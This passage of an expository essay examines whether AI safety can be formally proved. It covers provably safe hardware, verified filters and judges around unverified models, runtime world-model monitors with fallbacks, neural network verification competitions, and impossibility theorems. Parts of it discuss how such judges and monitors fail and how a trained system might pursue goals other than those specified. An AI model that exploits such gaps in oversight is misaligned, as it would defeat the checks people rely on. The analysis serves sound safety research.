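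Newer models probably do better, but these results are limited as evidence about AI safety. The programs in DafnyBench average about 70 lines, less than a hundredth of the length of seL4. Each task also included the specification, so the models did not have to work out what people wanted the program to do.

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain responsible for specifications, with help from AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that an AI could propose a specification, criticise one that somebody else wrote, or find cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. Finding such cases seems especially useful, because people often recognise a wrong answer more easily than a missing clause.

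In another of their examples, which would give AI more control, an AI would infer from the code of old, insecure software what the software was supposed to do, then replace it with a verified version. If the AI misunderstood the purpose, it would build the misunderstanding into the specification and then prove that the new program meets that specification. Translating a program from C to Rust carries less of this risk because the main requirement is that both versions behave alike, and people can state that without asking an AI what the original was for.

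### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro would extend proof-carrying code to the most powerful AI systems and the machines they run on. They propose that developers use AI to discover algorithms, implement these as code with proofs, and run it on hardware that rejects code without a valid proof. Similarly, a drone would not take off, and a DNA synthesiser would not start, until secure hardware had checked the request against a formal rule. Further rules would govern changes to these rules, for example by specifying a voting procedure.

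They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to defeat all three.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the AI in a system built to be proved safe would generally not be a neural network, because the workings of language models look too messy to verify. They argue that networks are powerful because they can learn, and that once training ends, ordinary software could carry out the same computation just as efficiently. Developers would therefore train a network, extract what it had learned as readable code, and verify the code. The AI might write this code itself, or a second AI might analyse the first one's network. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the first method may need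 an AI that is already as capable as people, which some researchers think would be too late.

Extraction works for a network that adds numbers, but it is much less certain that everything a language model has learned has a description short and orderly enough to verify. One can always copy a network's billions of numbers into a conventional program, but that program would be as hard to understand as the network.

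Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only their approach guarantees control. They say that even the largest computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may well find it. For a closed system and an exact model of it, they are right that a safety property with no proof can be violated, because if every state the system can reach were safe, a complete list of those states would be a proof.

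But the list might have 2³⁰⁰ entries, so a system can be safe even if nobody could ever write the proof down. A system can also have a flaw that no adversary could ever find. For example, anyone could break ordinary encryption by trying every key, but people rely on it because that would take far too long. The lack of a proof is a reason to worry about a system that faces a clever adversary, but it doesn't show that the adversary will succeed.

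### Does a provable AI have to halt?

A less ambitious design leaves the AI unverified and puts a verified filter around it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, assume a judge, a function that takes an input and a proposed output and returns true or false. The system releases the proposed output if the judge returns true, and otherwise releases a default output for which the judge always returns true. Every released output therefore satisfies the judge, whatever the model does. This is a general version of the clip, and Melo and colleagues give the example of clipping a number to between 0 and 1.

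Melo and colleagues require that the model always halt, because the filter can act only once the model has produced something. A single forward pass always halts. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never stop, so developers set a maximum length. An agent puts the model inside another loop, in which it plans, acts and reads the results, and this outer loop may have no limit. Melo and colleagues would add one, such as a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a certain number of steps.

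Melo and colleagues conclude that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, though they stress that it doesn't make the system aligned. Guaranteed halting isn't enough for decidability if inputs can be of any length. The earlier program that runs *p* for *n* steps always halts, but deciding whether it ever sends the forbidden command would settle whether *p* halts. Their argument works when the input has a fixed length of L bits, because one can then try all 2ᴸ possibilities. They mention 2⁸⁰ as a tractable size for such limits. At a trillion cases a second, one computer would need about 38,000 years to try that many, so in practice a verifier would still want a proof that avoids trying each case.

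A program doesn't have to halt to be proved safe, either. seL4 is meant to run until the computer is switched off. Its proof covers runs of any length because every request leaves the kernel's invariants true, just as every repetition of the division loop leaves *a* = *q* × *b* + *r* true. For the filter, the model only has to finish each output, and the system as a whole can run indefinitely.

Melo and colleagues also propose discouraging the AI from running for long by giving it the utility *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching a state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds every possible reward. For example, if no reward is above 100 and the penalty after *t* hours is *e* to the power 0.1*t*, the penalty exceeds every reward after about 46 hours. They say that this guarantees eventual halting, but the guarantee holds only if the system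 really maximises that utility, and they start from the worry that a trained system may pursue a different function from the one its designers specified. A counter that the system cannot alter avoids this problem.

Defining the judge is the greater difficulty. A judge that looks at one output at a time can approve ten refunds that are each within the limit but together exceed it. A running total solves this for refunds, but for most kinds of harm nobody knows what to add up. Melo and colleagues recognise that defining the judge is the main practical problem, and they set it aside.

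### Proofs about the outside world

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Tegmark and Omohundro, try to account for effects on the world. They use "guaranteed safe AI" to mean any approach that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and they rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide.

| Component | What it supplies | A weak version | A strong version |
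|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by another AI | A hand-written formal definition of broad safety properties |
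| Verifier | Evidence that the AI meets the specification, given the world model | Improvised tests | A formal proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure |

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues show with a calculation. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about *n* steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system meets the specification. For an equally valid proof about 10,000 steps, this lower bound is 99 per cent if ε is one in a million, but 37 per cent if ε is one in 10,000.

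People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, without predicting which will occur, and that the verifier could require safety under all of them. This is sensibly cautious, but the set is hard to choose. If it includes everything people might do, hardly any useful action will be provably safe, since somebody can misuse almost anything. If it is narrower, somebody will eventually do something outside it.

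Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for the dangers that matter most. Drones and DNA synthesisers are already sold without a proof that they can't cause harm, although such a proof would be very valuable. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one might have to simulate its effects over several years on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was close to the limit of what was possible. The simulation would also need measurements to start from. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 million gigabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what such a proof would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

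I find this objection convincing against a proof that a synthesiser will never make anything harmful, but less so against narrower guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues count a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens among the easier targets. Such a machine could compare every order with a list of dangerous sequences and refuse close matches. Proving that it compares the strings correctly would be ordinary software verification, plus some assumptions about the hardware. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, and an AI that is good at biology might design one.

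Dalrymple and colleagues answer the broader objection partly by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This works only for uncertainty that someone has thought to include. The bugs Fonseca found were in places where developers had assumed there was no uncertainty.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But such an AI only needs a model that is accurate about one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover everything an AI might do.

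Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right to me, and engineering has benefited from doing so. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theoretical understanding brought the rate below 0.4 per cent. Engineers achieved this without a perfect model of rivers and traffic. But Tegmark and Omohundro promise more than a low failure rate when they say that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. A proof shows only that something is impossible in the model, and the AI may still be able to do it in the real world.

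The supplement to If Anyone Builds It says the stronger promise, a proof that a superintelligence will be good, is probably impossible even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the world works. It argues that society should take justified risks rather than wait for a proof, but that building superintelligence with today's knowledge is so predictably disastrous that nobody needs such a strict standard to judge it.

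*On Controllability of AI* quotes Ben Goertzel's version of the worry, which is that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. That is a good answer about new physics, but Rowhammer involved only well-known laws. The circuit model had left out the electrical disturbance to keep the analysis manageable. Every practical model leaves things out, so this kind of failure is much more likely than a revolution in physics.

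Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend checking the world model while the system runs. If the monitor detects that the model no longer fits, a simpler backup takes over. A self-driving car can't safely switch itself off in traffic, so its backup would need to bring it to a safe stop, using a proof that makes weaker assumptions about the road. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Monitoring works best when it detects a mismatch before any damage occurs. Within a second, a car's sensors may detect road conditions that the model does not cover. If an AI advises millions of people, the first sign that the model was wrong about them may appear only after they have acted.

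## What can be proved about a neural network as it grows?

Training a neural network produces a long list of sums and multiplications, with no invariants to guide a proof as there were for seL4 and CompCert. But a trained network is in some respects convenient to verify. A forward pass always finishes, and on a real computer every number in it has a fixed number of digits. For inputs of a fixed length, someone could in principle check any exact claim about the outputs by trying every input. In practice there are far too many inputs, so a proof has to cover huge numbers of them at once.

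### How each unit can double the work

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a learned number, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

Verification would be easy without the ReLUs. A weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, and standard methods quickly find its largest value over a range of inputs. A ReLU has two modes, one for positive totals and one for negative totals. If we fix the mode of every unit, the network reduces to weighted sums again. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, as many as a 300-bit memory has states.

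A proof can often avoid most of these combinations. Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, two units, and the output

*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

Suppose the specification is that *y* never exceeds 1. Each unit outputs at most 1, but this shows only that *y* is at most 2. The proof works if we split the problem at 0. When *x* is positive, the second unit outputs 0 and *y* equals *x*. When *x* is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and *y* equals −*x*. A specification that covered only inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 would need no split, because neither unit changes mode in that range. The difficulty therefore depends on the width of the input range as well as the size of the network.

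No known method avoids the doubling in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether some input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. An NP-complete problem has solutions that are quick to check, here by running the network once, but finding them is at least as hard as for any other problem of that kind. Most experts believe that every method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network, and a simplified version goes like this:

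1. Take a formula such as "(*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *a* or *c* or *d*)". Determining whether some choice of true and false makes a formula of this kind true is called 3-SAT, and it is NP-complete.
2. Build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each letter, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
3. For the first bracket, add the unit max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*)). It outputs 0 if the bracket is true and 1 if it is false. Do the same for the other bracket.
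4. To exclude values such as ½, add the term *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) for each letter *x*. It is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1, and positive in between.
5. Let the network output the total. The total is 0 exactly when the inputs make the formula true, so a fast way to tell whether any network's output can reach 0 would also solve 3-SAT.

This result covers all ReLU networks, including ones built to encode a hard puzzle. Verification tools can often handle even these. An annual competition for such tools includes 100 networks made from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four tools settled all of them correctly.

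### Collision avoidance with 300 units

Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five measurements as input, such as the speeds of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and scores five pieces of advice. One is "clear of conflict", and the others are weak and strong turns to the left and right. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 learned numbers.

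Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the specification. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats each ReLU's input and output as separate quantities, which may temporarily fail to match, and repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem on a unit only after repairing that unit five times. After splitting on about a tenth of the units, it could often work out the modes of the rest. Reluplex answered all eight simple test questions in under two minutes each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered only three, given four hours for each question.

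The team then checked ten properties that mattered to the designers. One requires that when an intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must not cross a threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours total and ran out of time on the other four. It also proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. For another property, it found a counterexample, which confirmed a fault also seen in simulations. The developers planned to fix the fault by retraining.

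One property failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested because of a flaw in the specification, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. The networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they sometimes break this rule, and the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The successful proofs cover only the advice the networks give. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advice prevents collisions, which would require a model of how aircraft move.

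Tools have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a time limit of under two minutes per question. The winning tool completed many of the proofs in about two seconds.

### The largest verified networks

Each tool in the competition gets a network, a specification and a time limit, and must prove the specification, produce a counterexample or give up. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered about 94 per cent of the questions, proving the specification in 1,982 cases and finding counterexamples in 1,182.

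α,β-CROWN encloses each unit's output between a line above and a line below, then carries these bounds from layer to layer. If the final bounds are too loose, it splits the problem and tries again, and it handles many of the resulting cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The table gives the best result for a few of the networks, leaving aside one doubtful claim about transformers discussed below. "Settled" means that a tool either proved the specification or found a counterexample.

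| Network | Learned numbers | Inputs that each specification covers | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A region around rewordings of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Broad ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to one picture | 123 of 200 |
| Picture classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | Slight changes to one picture | 160 of 200 |
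| VGGNet16, a large picture classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values of one picture | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters doesn't determine how hard it is to prove things about a network. The largest network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winning tool proved all 18 of its specifications. Differences in the questions explain part of this, since changing a single pixel may leave most units in the same mode. The way a network computes also matters. The competition includes three traffic-sign recognisers whose learned numbers are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. The tools found counterexamples for up to 36 of the 45 specifications but proved none.

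Most specifications for picture classifiers concern local robustness. If a network labels a particular picture "cat", it must still do so when someone changes each pixel by no more than a small amount. Proving this is useful against an attacker who alters pictures slightly, but each proof covers only small changes to one picture and doesn't show that the original label was right. A proof about ACAS Xu covers a whole class of encounters, which is much closer to what people mean by "safe". For networks with millions of parameters, most proofs have been of local robustness.

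Developers can also train a network so that proofs about it are easier, much as the seL4 team avoided awkward features of C. In one benchmark of classifiers trained this way, the best at one level of robustness labels 85 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60 per cent as both correct and robust. A smaller version labels slightly fewer correctly, 84 per cent, but 66 per cent could be certified. When the researchers trained both networks for changes four times as large, their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to about 57 per cent. Ellen's claim that firm limits reduce ability is true here, although better training methods might reduce the loss of accuracy.

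How hard a function is to verify also depends on how the network computes it. ReluSplitter takes a network and produces another with identical behaviour but more units that can switch modes within the range of inputs. The same specification holds for both networks but is harder to prove for the second. This is a practical example of the difference between a semantic property and a property of the program's text. Proof tools have to work from the text, which training selects only for how well it scores.

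### Who checks the verifier?

Verification tools are large programs and contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The tool in fourth place had 94 such answers, and the winner had one. Some networks were included in the competition only to catch these errors. Their makers planted counterexamples that are hard to find, so a tool that reports the specification as proved must be wrong.

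Many verification methods also treat numbers as exact, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds them at every step. When a result is close to a boundary, rounding can move it to the other side. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers fixed the version of the software that runs the networks to make borderline cases reproducible, but acknowledge that this does not make the verdicts in those cases valid on every machine.

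Vibecheck, the second-place tool, scored close to the winner, and none of its answers were counted as wrong. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's hope that AI will do much of the work of verification, though answering a few thousand questions without a known error doesn't prove that a verifier is correct. The organisers hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as in proof-carrying code.

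### Transformers are harder

Language models are transformers, networks in which each position in the input draws information from other positions. A step called attention determines how much to draw from each one. Attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so fixing the modes of the ReLUs no longer reduces the network to weighted sums. Bounding each quantity separately also gives only loose bounds on their product.

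The vision transformers in the competition have just two or three layers, and their makers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. They label only about 60 per cent of test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 specifications, each of which allowed every pixel to change by 1/255 of its full range. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200, but this is weak evidence for two reasons. The benchmark's designers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably do well. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

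The competition's sentence classifiers give an idea of what people can verify about language. One detects when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The winning tool proved that the classifier gave the right answer throughout the box in 418 cases, and found a counterexample in the other 662. These proofs cover only the small network. The list for a new rewording could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

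*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a bounding method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The method is meant to certify that the model's choice of next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same if the numbers representing the input change slightly. It multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, sampling showed that some certificates were wrong. When the factor was 2, tests on 450 combinations of input and neighbourhood (the range of changes allowed), across GPT-2 and a smaller model, found no wrong certificates, but the share of cases certified at one neighbourhood size fell from 54 to 40 per cent. Because researchers chose the factor by testing, these certificates are weaker than a mathematical proof.

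### When is verification undecidable for transformers?

Undecidability returns for some idealised transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any input makes a given encoder output 1, where an encoder is a transformer that reads a whole input and produces a single output. Many safety questions take this form, since one can build an encoder that outputs 1 whenever something forbidden happens.

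If inputs can be of any length and the encoder calculates with unlimited precision, no procedure can determine for every encoder whether it accepts at least one input. The proof uses tiling puzzles, in which coloured tiles must fill a region so that neighbouring edges match. These puzzles can imitate the steps of a Turing machine. An input to the encoder describes an attempted tiling, and the encoder checks whether the tiles match. Since inputs can be arbitrarily long, one encoder can check tilings of any size, and it accepts some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The question remains undecidable even if the number of digits in the calculations grows only slowly with the length of the input.

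Either of two restrictions makes the question decidable. The first is a maximum input length, which leaves a finite list of inputs to try. The second is storing numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do. An encoder then has only finitely many ways to represent a position, so the representations eventually repeat. Sälzer and colleagues prove that this second restriction is enough even when inputs can have any length.

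The decidable versions can still be extremely hard. For encoders with a fixed number of digits, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The time hierarchy results mentioned earlier prove that no fast method exists for a NEXPTIME-hard problem, whereas for an NP-complete problem this is only widely believed. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) obtained a still higher level of difficulty for another idealised type of transformer, in which each attention step selects a single position. They attribute this to the ability of a small transformer to express a rule that would take an enormous description in more traditional forms.

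These are again worst cases over a whole class of networks, and Sälzer and colleagues note that their theorems don't rule out methods that sometimes return no answer. A real language model also has fixed precision and a limit on its input length, so undecidability does not prevent a proof about one forward pass. The number of possible inputs is a more practical obstacle. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ inputs of the full length, and frontier models accept far longer inputs.

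A clip works even on the largest model, which will never output a token that the developer has deleted from its list of possible outputs. But a dangerous message rarely depends on one token, and the model can usually express the same content with others. Nobody has an exact specification for a claim such as "never gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent", and a proof would have to use what the model has learned. No published method comes close to proving such a claim for a frontier model.

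### Understanding a network to shorten the proof

α,β-CROWN works without any explanation of why a network gives the right answers. An explanation might make proofs shorter, just as the observation that *x* + *y* never changes replaced infinitely many tests of the `add` program. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network computes its outputs.

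"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 tiny transformers trained to output the largest number in a list of K numbers. Each has a single layer, with attention but none of the ReLU units described above. The paper aims to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy, the share of possible lists for which it gives the right answer. It compares 102 ways of constructing the proof by how much computation each needs and how close its bound comes to the true accuracy.

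The simplest way to prove a bound is to run the network on every possible list. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists. This gives an exact bound, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64.

A shorter proof uses how the network works. Attention gives most of its weight to the largest number in the list, and the rest of the network outputs whichever number receives the most weight. One can therefore group lists that share a few features, such as the largest number, the next largest and the last one. For each group, one then checks the worst case, in which the other numbers draw as much weight away from the largest as possible. If the network still gives the right answer, it does so for every list in the group. There are at most 64³ groups, about 262,000, however long the lists are. The researchers found still shorter proofs by replacing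 tables of learned numbers with simpler approximations.

The shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds. If a network is right 99.9 per cent of the time but a proof based on an explanation guarantees only 60 per cent, either the explanation leaves out something the network relies on or the proof does not make full use of the explanation. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest that the bound can be used to grade the explanation. This is a stricter test than most interpretability research has to pass, because a plausible explanation gets no credit unless it accounts for the network's performance.

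They also identified the main obstacle, which they call compounding structureless errors. The learned numbers always differ slightly from the tidy pattern an explanation describes. These differences follow no pattern, so a proof can't summarise them briefly and must allow for all of them pushing in the harmful direction. For example, if 100 errors are each at most 0.01, a proof must allow for a total of 1, even though the total would typically be around 0.1 if their signs were random. In a network with many layers, the allowance for one layer adds to the uncertainty about the next, until the bound is useless.

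Gross and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They could not much shorten the part of the proof that deals with how the network turns the chosen number into an output, and none of the proofs taught them anything fundamentally new about the networks. Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross (2025) had more success in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, which studies small networks trained to combine the elements of a finite group, a mathematical structure that generalises addition on a clock face. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful bound on accuracy. The paper's own explanation led to a proof about three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The better explanation gave a better bound, which is encouraging, but the proof could not guarantee that accuracy for more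 than half of the networks, even though the task has an exact mathematical description.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks for testing how far researchers can get in fully explaining a network. It contains transformers and recurrent networks. Recurrent networks read their input one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward from each step to the next. Each network in the collection performs a simple, exactly defined task, and they range in size from 8 to 1,408 parameters.

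*AlgZoo* reports that the largest network ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters and determines which of three numbers is the second largest. ARC also put considerable effort into a 432-parameter network that does the same for ten numbers, but did not fully explain it. A person could write a correct program for this task in a few lines, but training found some other method.

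For ARC, to "fully understand" a network, researchers need an explanation that lets them calculate its accuracy at least as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs. Finding a few units with recognisable roles isn't enough. ARC thinks researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. *AlgZoo* argues that models with a few hundred parameters probably need to become easy to explain before anyone can fully explain a language model with billions.

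This conclusion is about full explanations and doesn't apply to every proof. The ACAS Xu networks have about 30 times as many parameters as the one ARC couldn't fully explain, yet tools prove things about them in seconds without explaining how they work. A proof may need very little understanding of the network if the specification is exact and covers a manageable range of inputs. AlgZoo is more discouraging for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to extract what a network has learned as readable code and verify the code, because that plan needs an explanation of everything important that the network does. Researchers cannot yet reliably produce such an explanation for a network with a few hundred parameters.

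### Estimates without a proof

ARC responds to the problem of structureless errors by no longer requiring proof. Its researchers want heuristic explanations, which use a network's structure to estimate its behaviour and may turn out to be wrong. They usually start by assuming that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason they aren't. The coin-flip estimate for Antihydra relied on this kind of assumption. For the 100 small errors, a heuristic explanation could use the typical total of 0.1 instead of the worst case of 1.

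Without a proof, we need another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Jacob Hilton of ARC proposed a method in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). He adds the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour once we have the explanation to the surprise in the explanation itself, and a lower total is better. Take a circuit with six on-off inputs that outputs 1 in all 64 cases. If we treat each output as a coin flip, this is as surprising as 64 heads in a row, which is 64 bits of surprise. Now suppose we notice that the last step computes "*z* or not *z*", where *z* is the result of an earlier step. The output has to be 1, so the total falls to the few bits needed to describe this coincidence. Listing the 64 outputs would not lower the total, because the list itself would contain 64 bits of surprise.

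One possible use is to estimate the probability of rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a test with a million random inputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it, but a company with billions of users would see it happen. An estimate based on the model's workings might reveal the danger even if no one has found an example.

Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using transformers with one to four layers. Some of their methods extrapolated from the numbers inside the network. Others searched for inputs that produced the rare output, then corrected for the bias this search introduced. On these small models, both kinds of method did better than random testing, and the search methods did best.

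Heuristic estimates also have weaknesses that proofs do not. They describe average behavior over a specified distribution of inputs, but an attacker searching for a harmful input isn't drawing from that distribution. Their independence assumptions can also fail, because training adjusts all the parameters together and can make errors correlated. An estimate can be revised once someone discovers such a correlation, but until then nothing in the estimate reveals it, whereas a proof would have had to rule it out.

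## Do the newer impossibility proofs apply to real AI systems?

Researchers have proved only narrow properties of large trained networks, but better tools or training methods could change that. Papers from 2025 and 2026 claim to prove limits that no tool could remove. The older proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is about checking arbitrary programs, so it leaves open whether one particular program, such as an AI, can be checked. The newer papers try to close this gap by starting from one chosen system, assuming limited memory, or letting the system rewrite itself. All of them are preprints, which don't require peer review.

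### A program about its own judge

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI that receives problems and either answers each one or abstains. They define three properties:

- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. Abstaining does not count as wrong.
- A group of people *trust* the system if they assume that it is accurate, whether because of a proof or because of experience.
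- The system reasons at *human level* if it can solve every problem instance for which a person has a provably correct solution. A system that answers only some of the time still qualifies, provided that its chance of answering is never zero.

The paper's theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. Parts of the paper use "safe" for accurate and "AGI" for human-level, which makes the result sound more alarming than it is. A system that is safe in this sense could still do great harm by giving correct answers to people who would misuse them.

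One of the problems they study is whether a given program halts on every input. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the system, A, always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question:

1. Write a program G that contains a copy of A and asks it whether G halts.
2. If A answers "halts", G enters an endless loop. If A gives any other answer, including "don't know", G stops.
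3. Suppose that A answers "halts". Then G loops forever and the answer is false, so an accurate A never gives it.
4. A therefore gives some other answer, and G stops. "Does not halt" would also be false, so A must abstain.
5. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that G halts. They have solved an instance on which A abstains.

The full proof also covers systems that use chance or sometimes run forever. In that version, G receives a written record of a run of A, instead of running A itself, and checks whether the record is valid, a check that always finishes.

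The proof adds trust to Turing's construction. Turing showed that every halting tester fails on some program, and trust allows people to succeed on that same program. The usual objection about arbitrary programs doesn't apply, because the theorem holds for each particular system, however its developers built it.

However, the theorem assumes that the system is accurate, and it leaves open whether people can prove this. Take the checker that outputs "halts" for programs without loops and "don't know" for all others. It is obviously accurate. G contains a loop, so the checker outputs "don't know", although G halts. The theorem is right about this checker, but nobody expected the checker to match a person.

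### Does failing on G matter?

The argument depends mostly on its definition of human-level reasoning, under which a single failure disqualifies a system. People also fail this standard. Suppose a program asks a mathematician named Hanna whether it will halt, loops if she says yes, and stops if she says anything else. If Hanna is never wrong, she can't say yes, but a colleague who trusts her can see that the program will halt. Hanna may understand this as well as her colleague does, but she can't give the answer because the program's behavior depends on what she says.

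A second AI that trusts A can also solve the instance about G. A could even print the explanation "if A is accurate, G halts", as long as its official verdict remained "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human minds can do what no machine can. They also correctly point out that retraining A to handle G would produce a new system with a new G on which it must abstain, but each new G is still a program that does nothing useful.

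They suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the system judging them may not be far-fetched once AI is general-purpose. Developers do ask AI models to review software that calls the same model, but such software rarely does the opposite of the model's verdict. If the software sends the model one question, waits for a fixed time and then finishes regardless of the reply, the model can correctly answer that the software halts.

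The theorem has a version for limited time, which uses the same kind of program as Pérez-Acle's result about time limits. When asked whether the program halts within T steps, A must abstain or spend nearly T steps, while a person who trusts A can show in a few lines, however large T is, that the program doesn't halt in that time. So a form of the result holds on a finite machine, as a limit on speed. A limit also remains when a little error is allowed. If a system always finishes, and its chance of answering "halts" must be within 0.25 of a program's true chance of halting, then there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent but on which the system always abstains.

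Accepting the theorem sacrifices little safety, because a verifier that abstains on G can still be accurate, and people can still rely on it for the programs it approves.

### What a finite record can settle

A gatekeeper who wants a verdict on every program faces a stricter limit. In Pérez-Acle's main theorem, the gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and each entry must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, the evidence that a program sends a forbidden command could be the number of steps it takes to do so. The theorem concerns three rules:

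| Rule | Can evidence expose every violation? | Can evidence clear every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Never send the forbidden command | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program received | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The Rice–Shapiro theorem, an extension of Rice's theorem, had already given the one-sided pattern in the first row for the functions that programs compute. Comparing the two reports can't expose every leak of a secret, because when one report is shorter, an observer can't tell whether it is finished or just slow. Suppose a program publishes a 0 if it received the first secret. If it received the second, it runs some other program *p* and publishes a 0 only if *p* halts. The reports differ exactly when *p* never halts, so a method that could expose every such leak could also confirm this for every *p* that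 never halts, which no method can do. The third rule fails on both sides because a finite record covers only finitely many requests, and a request that has gone unanswered so far might still get an answer.

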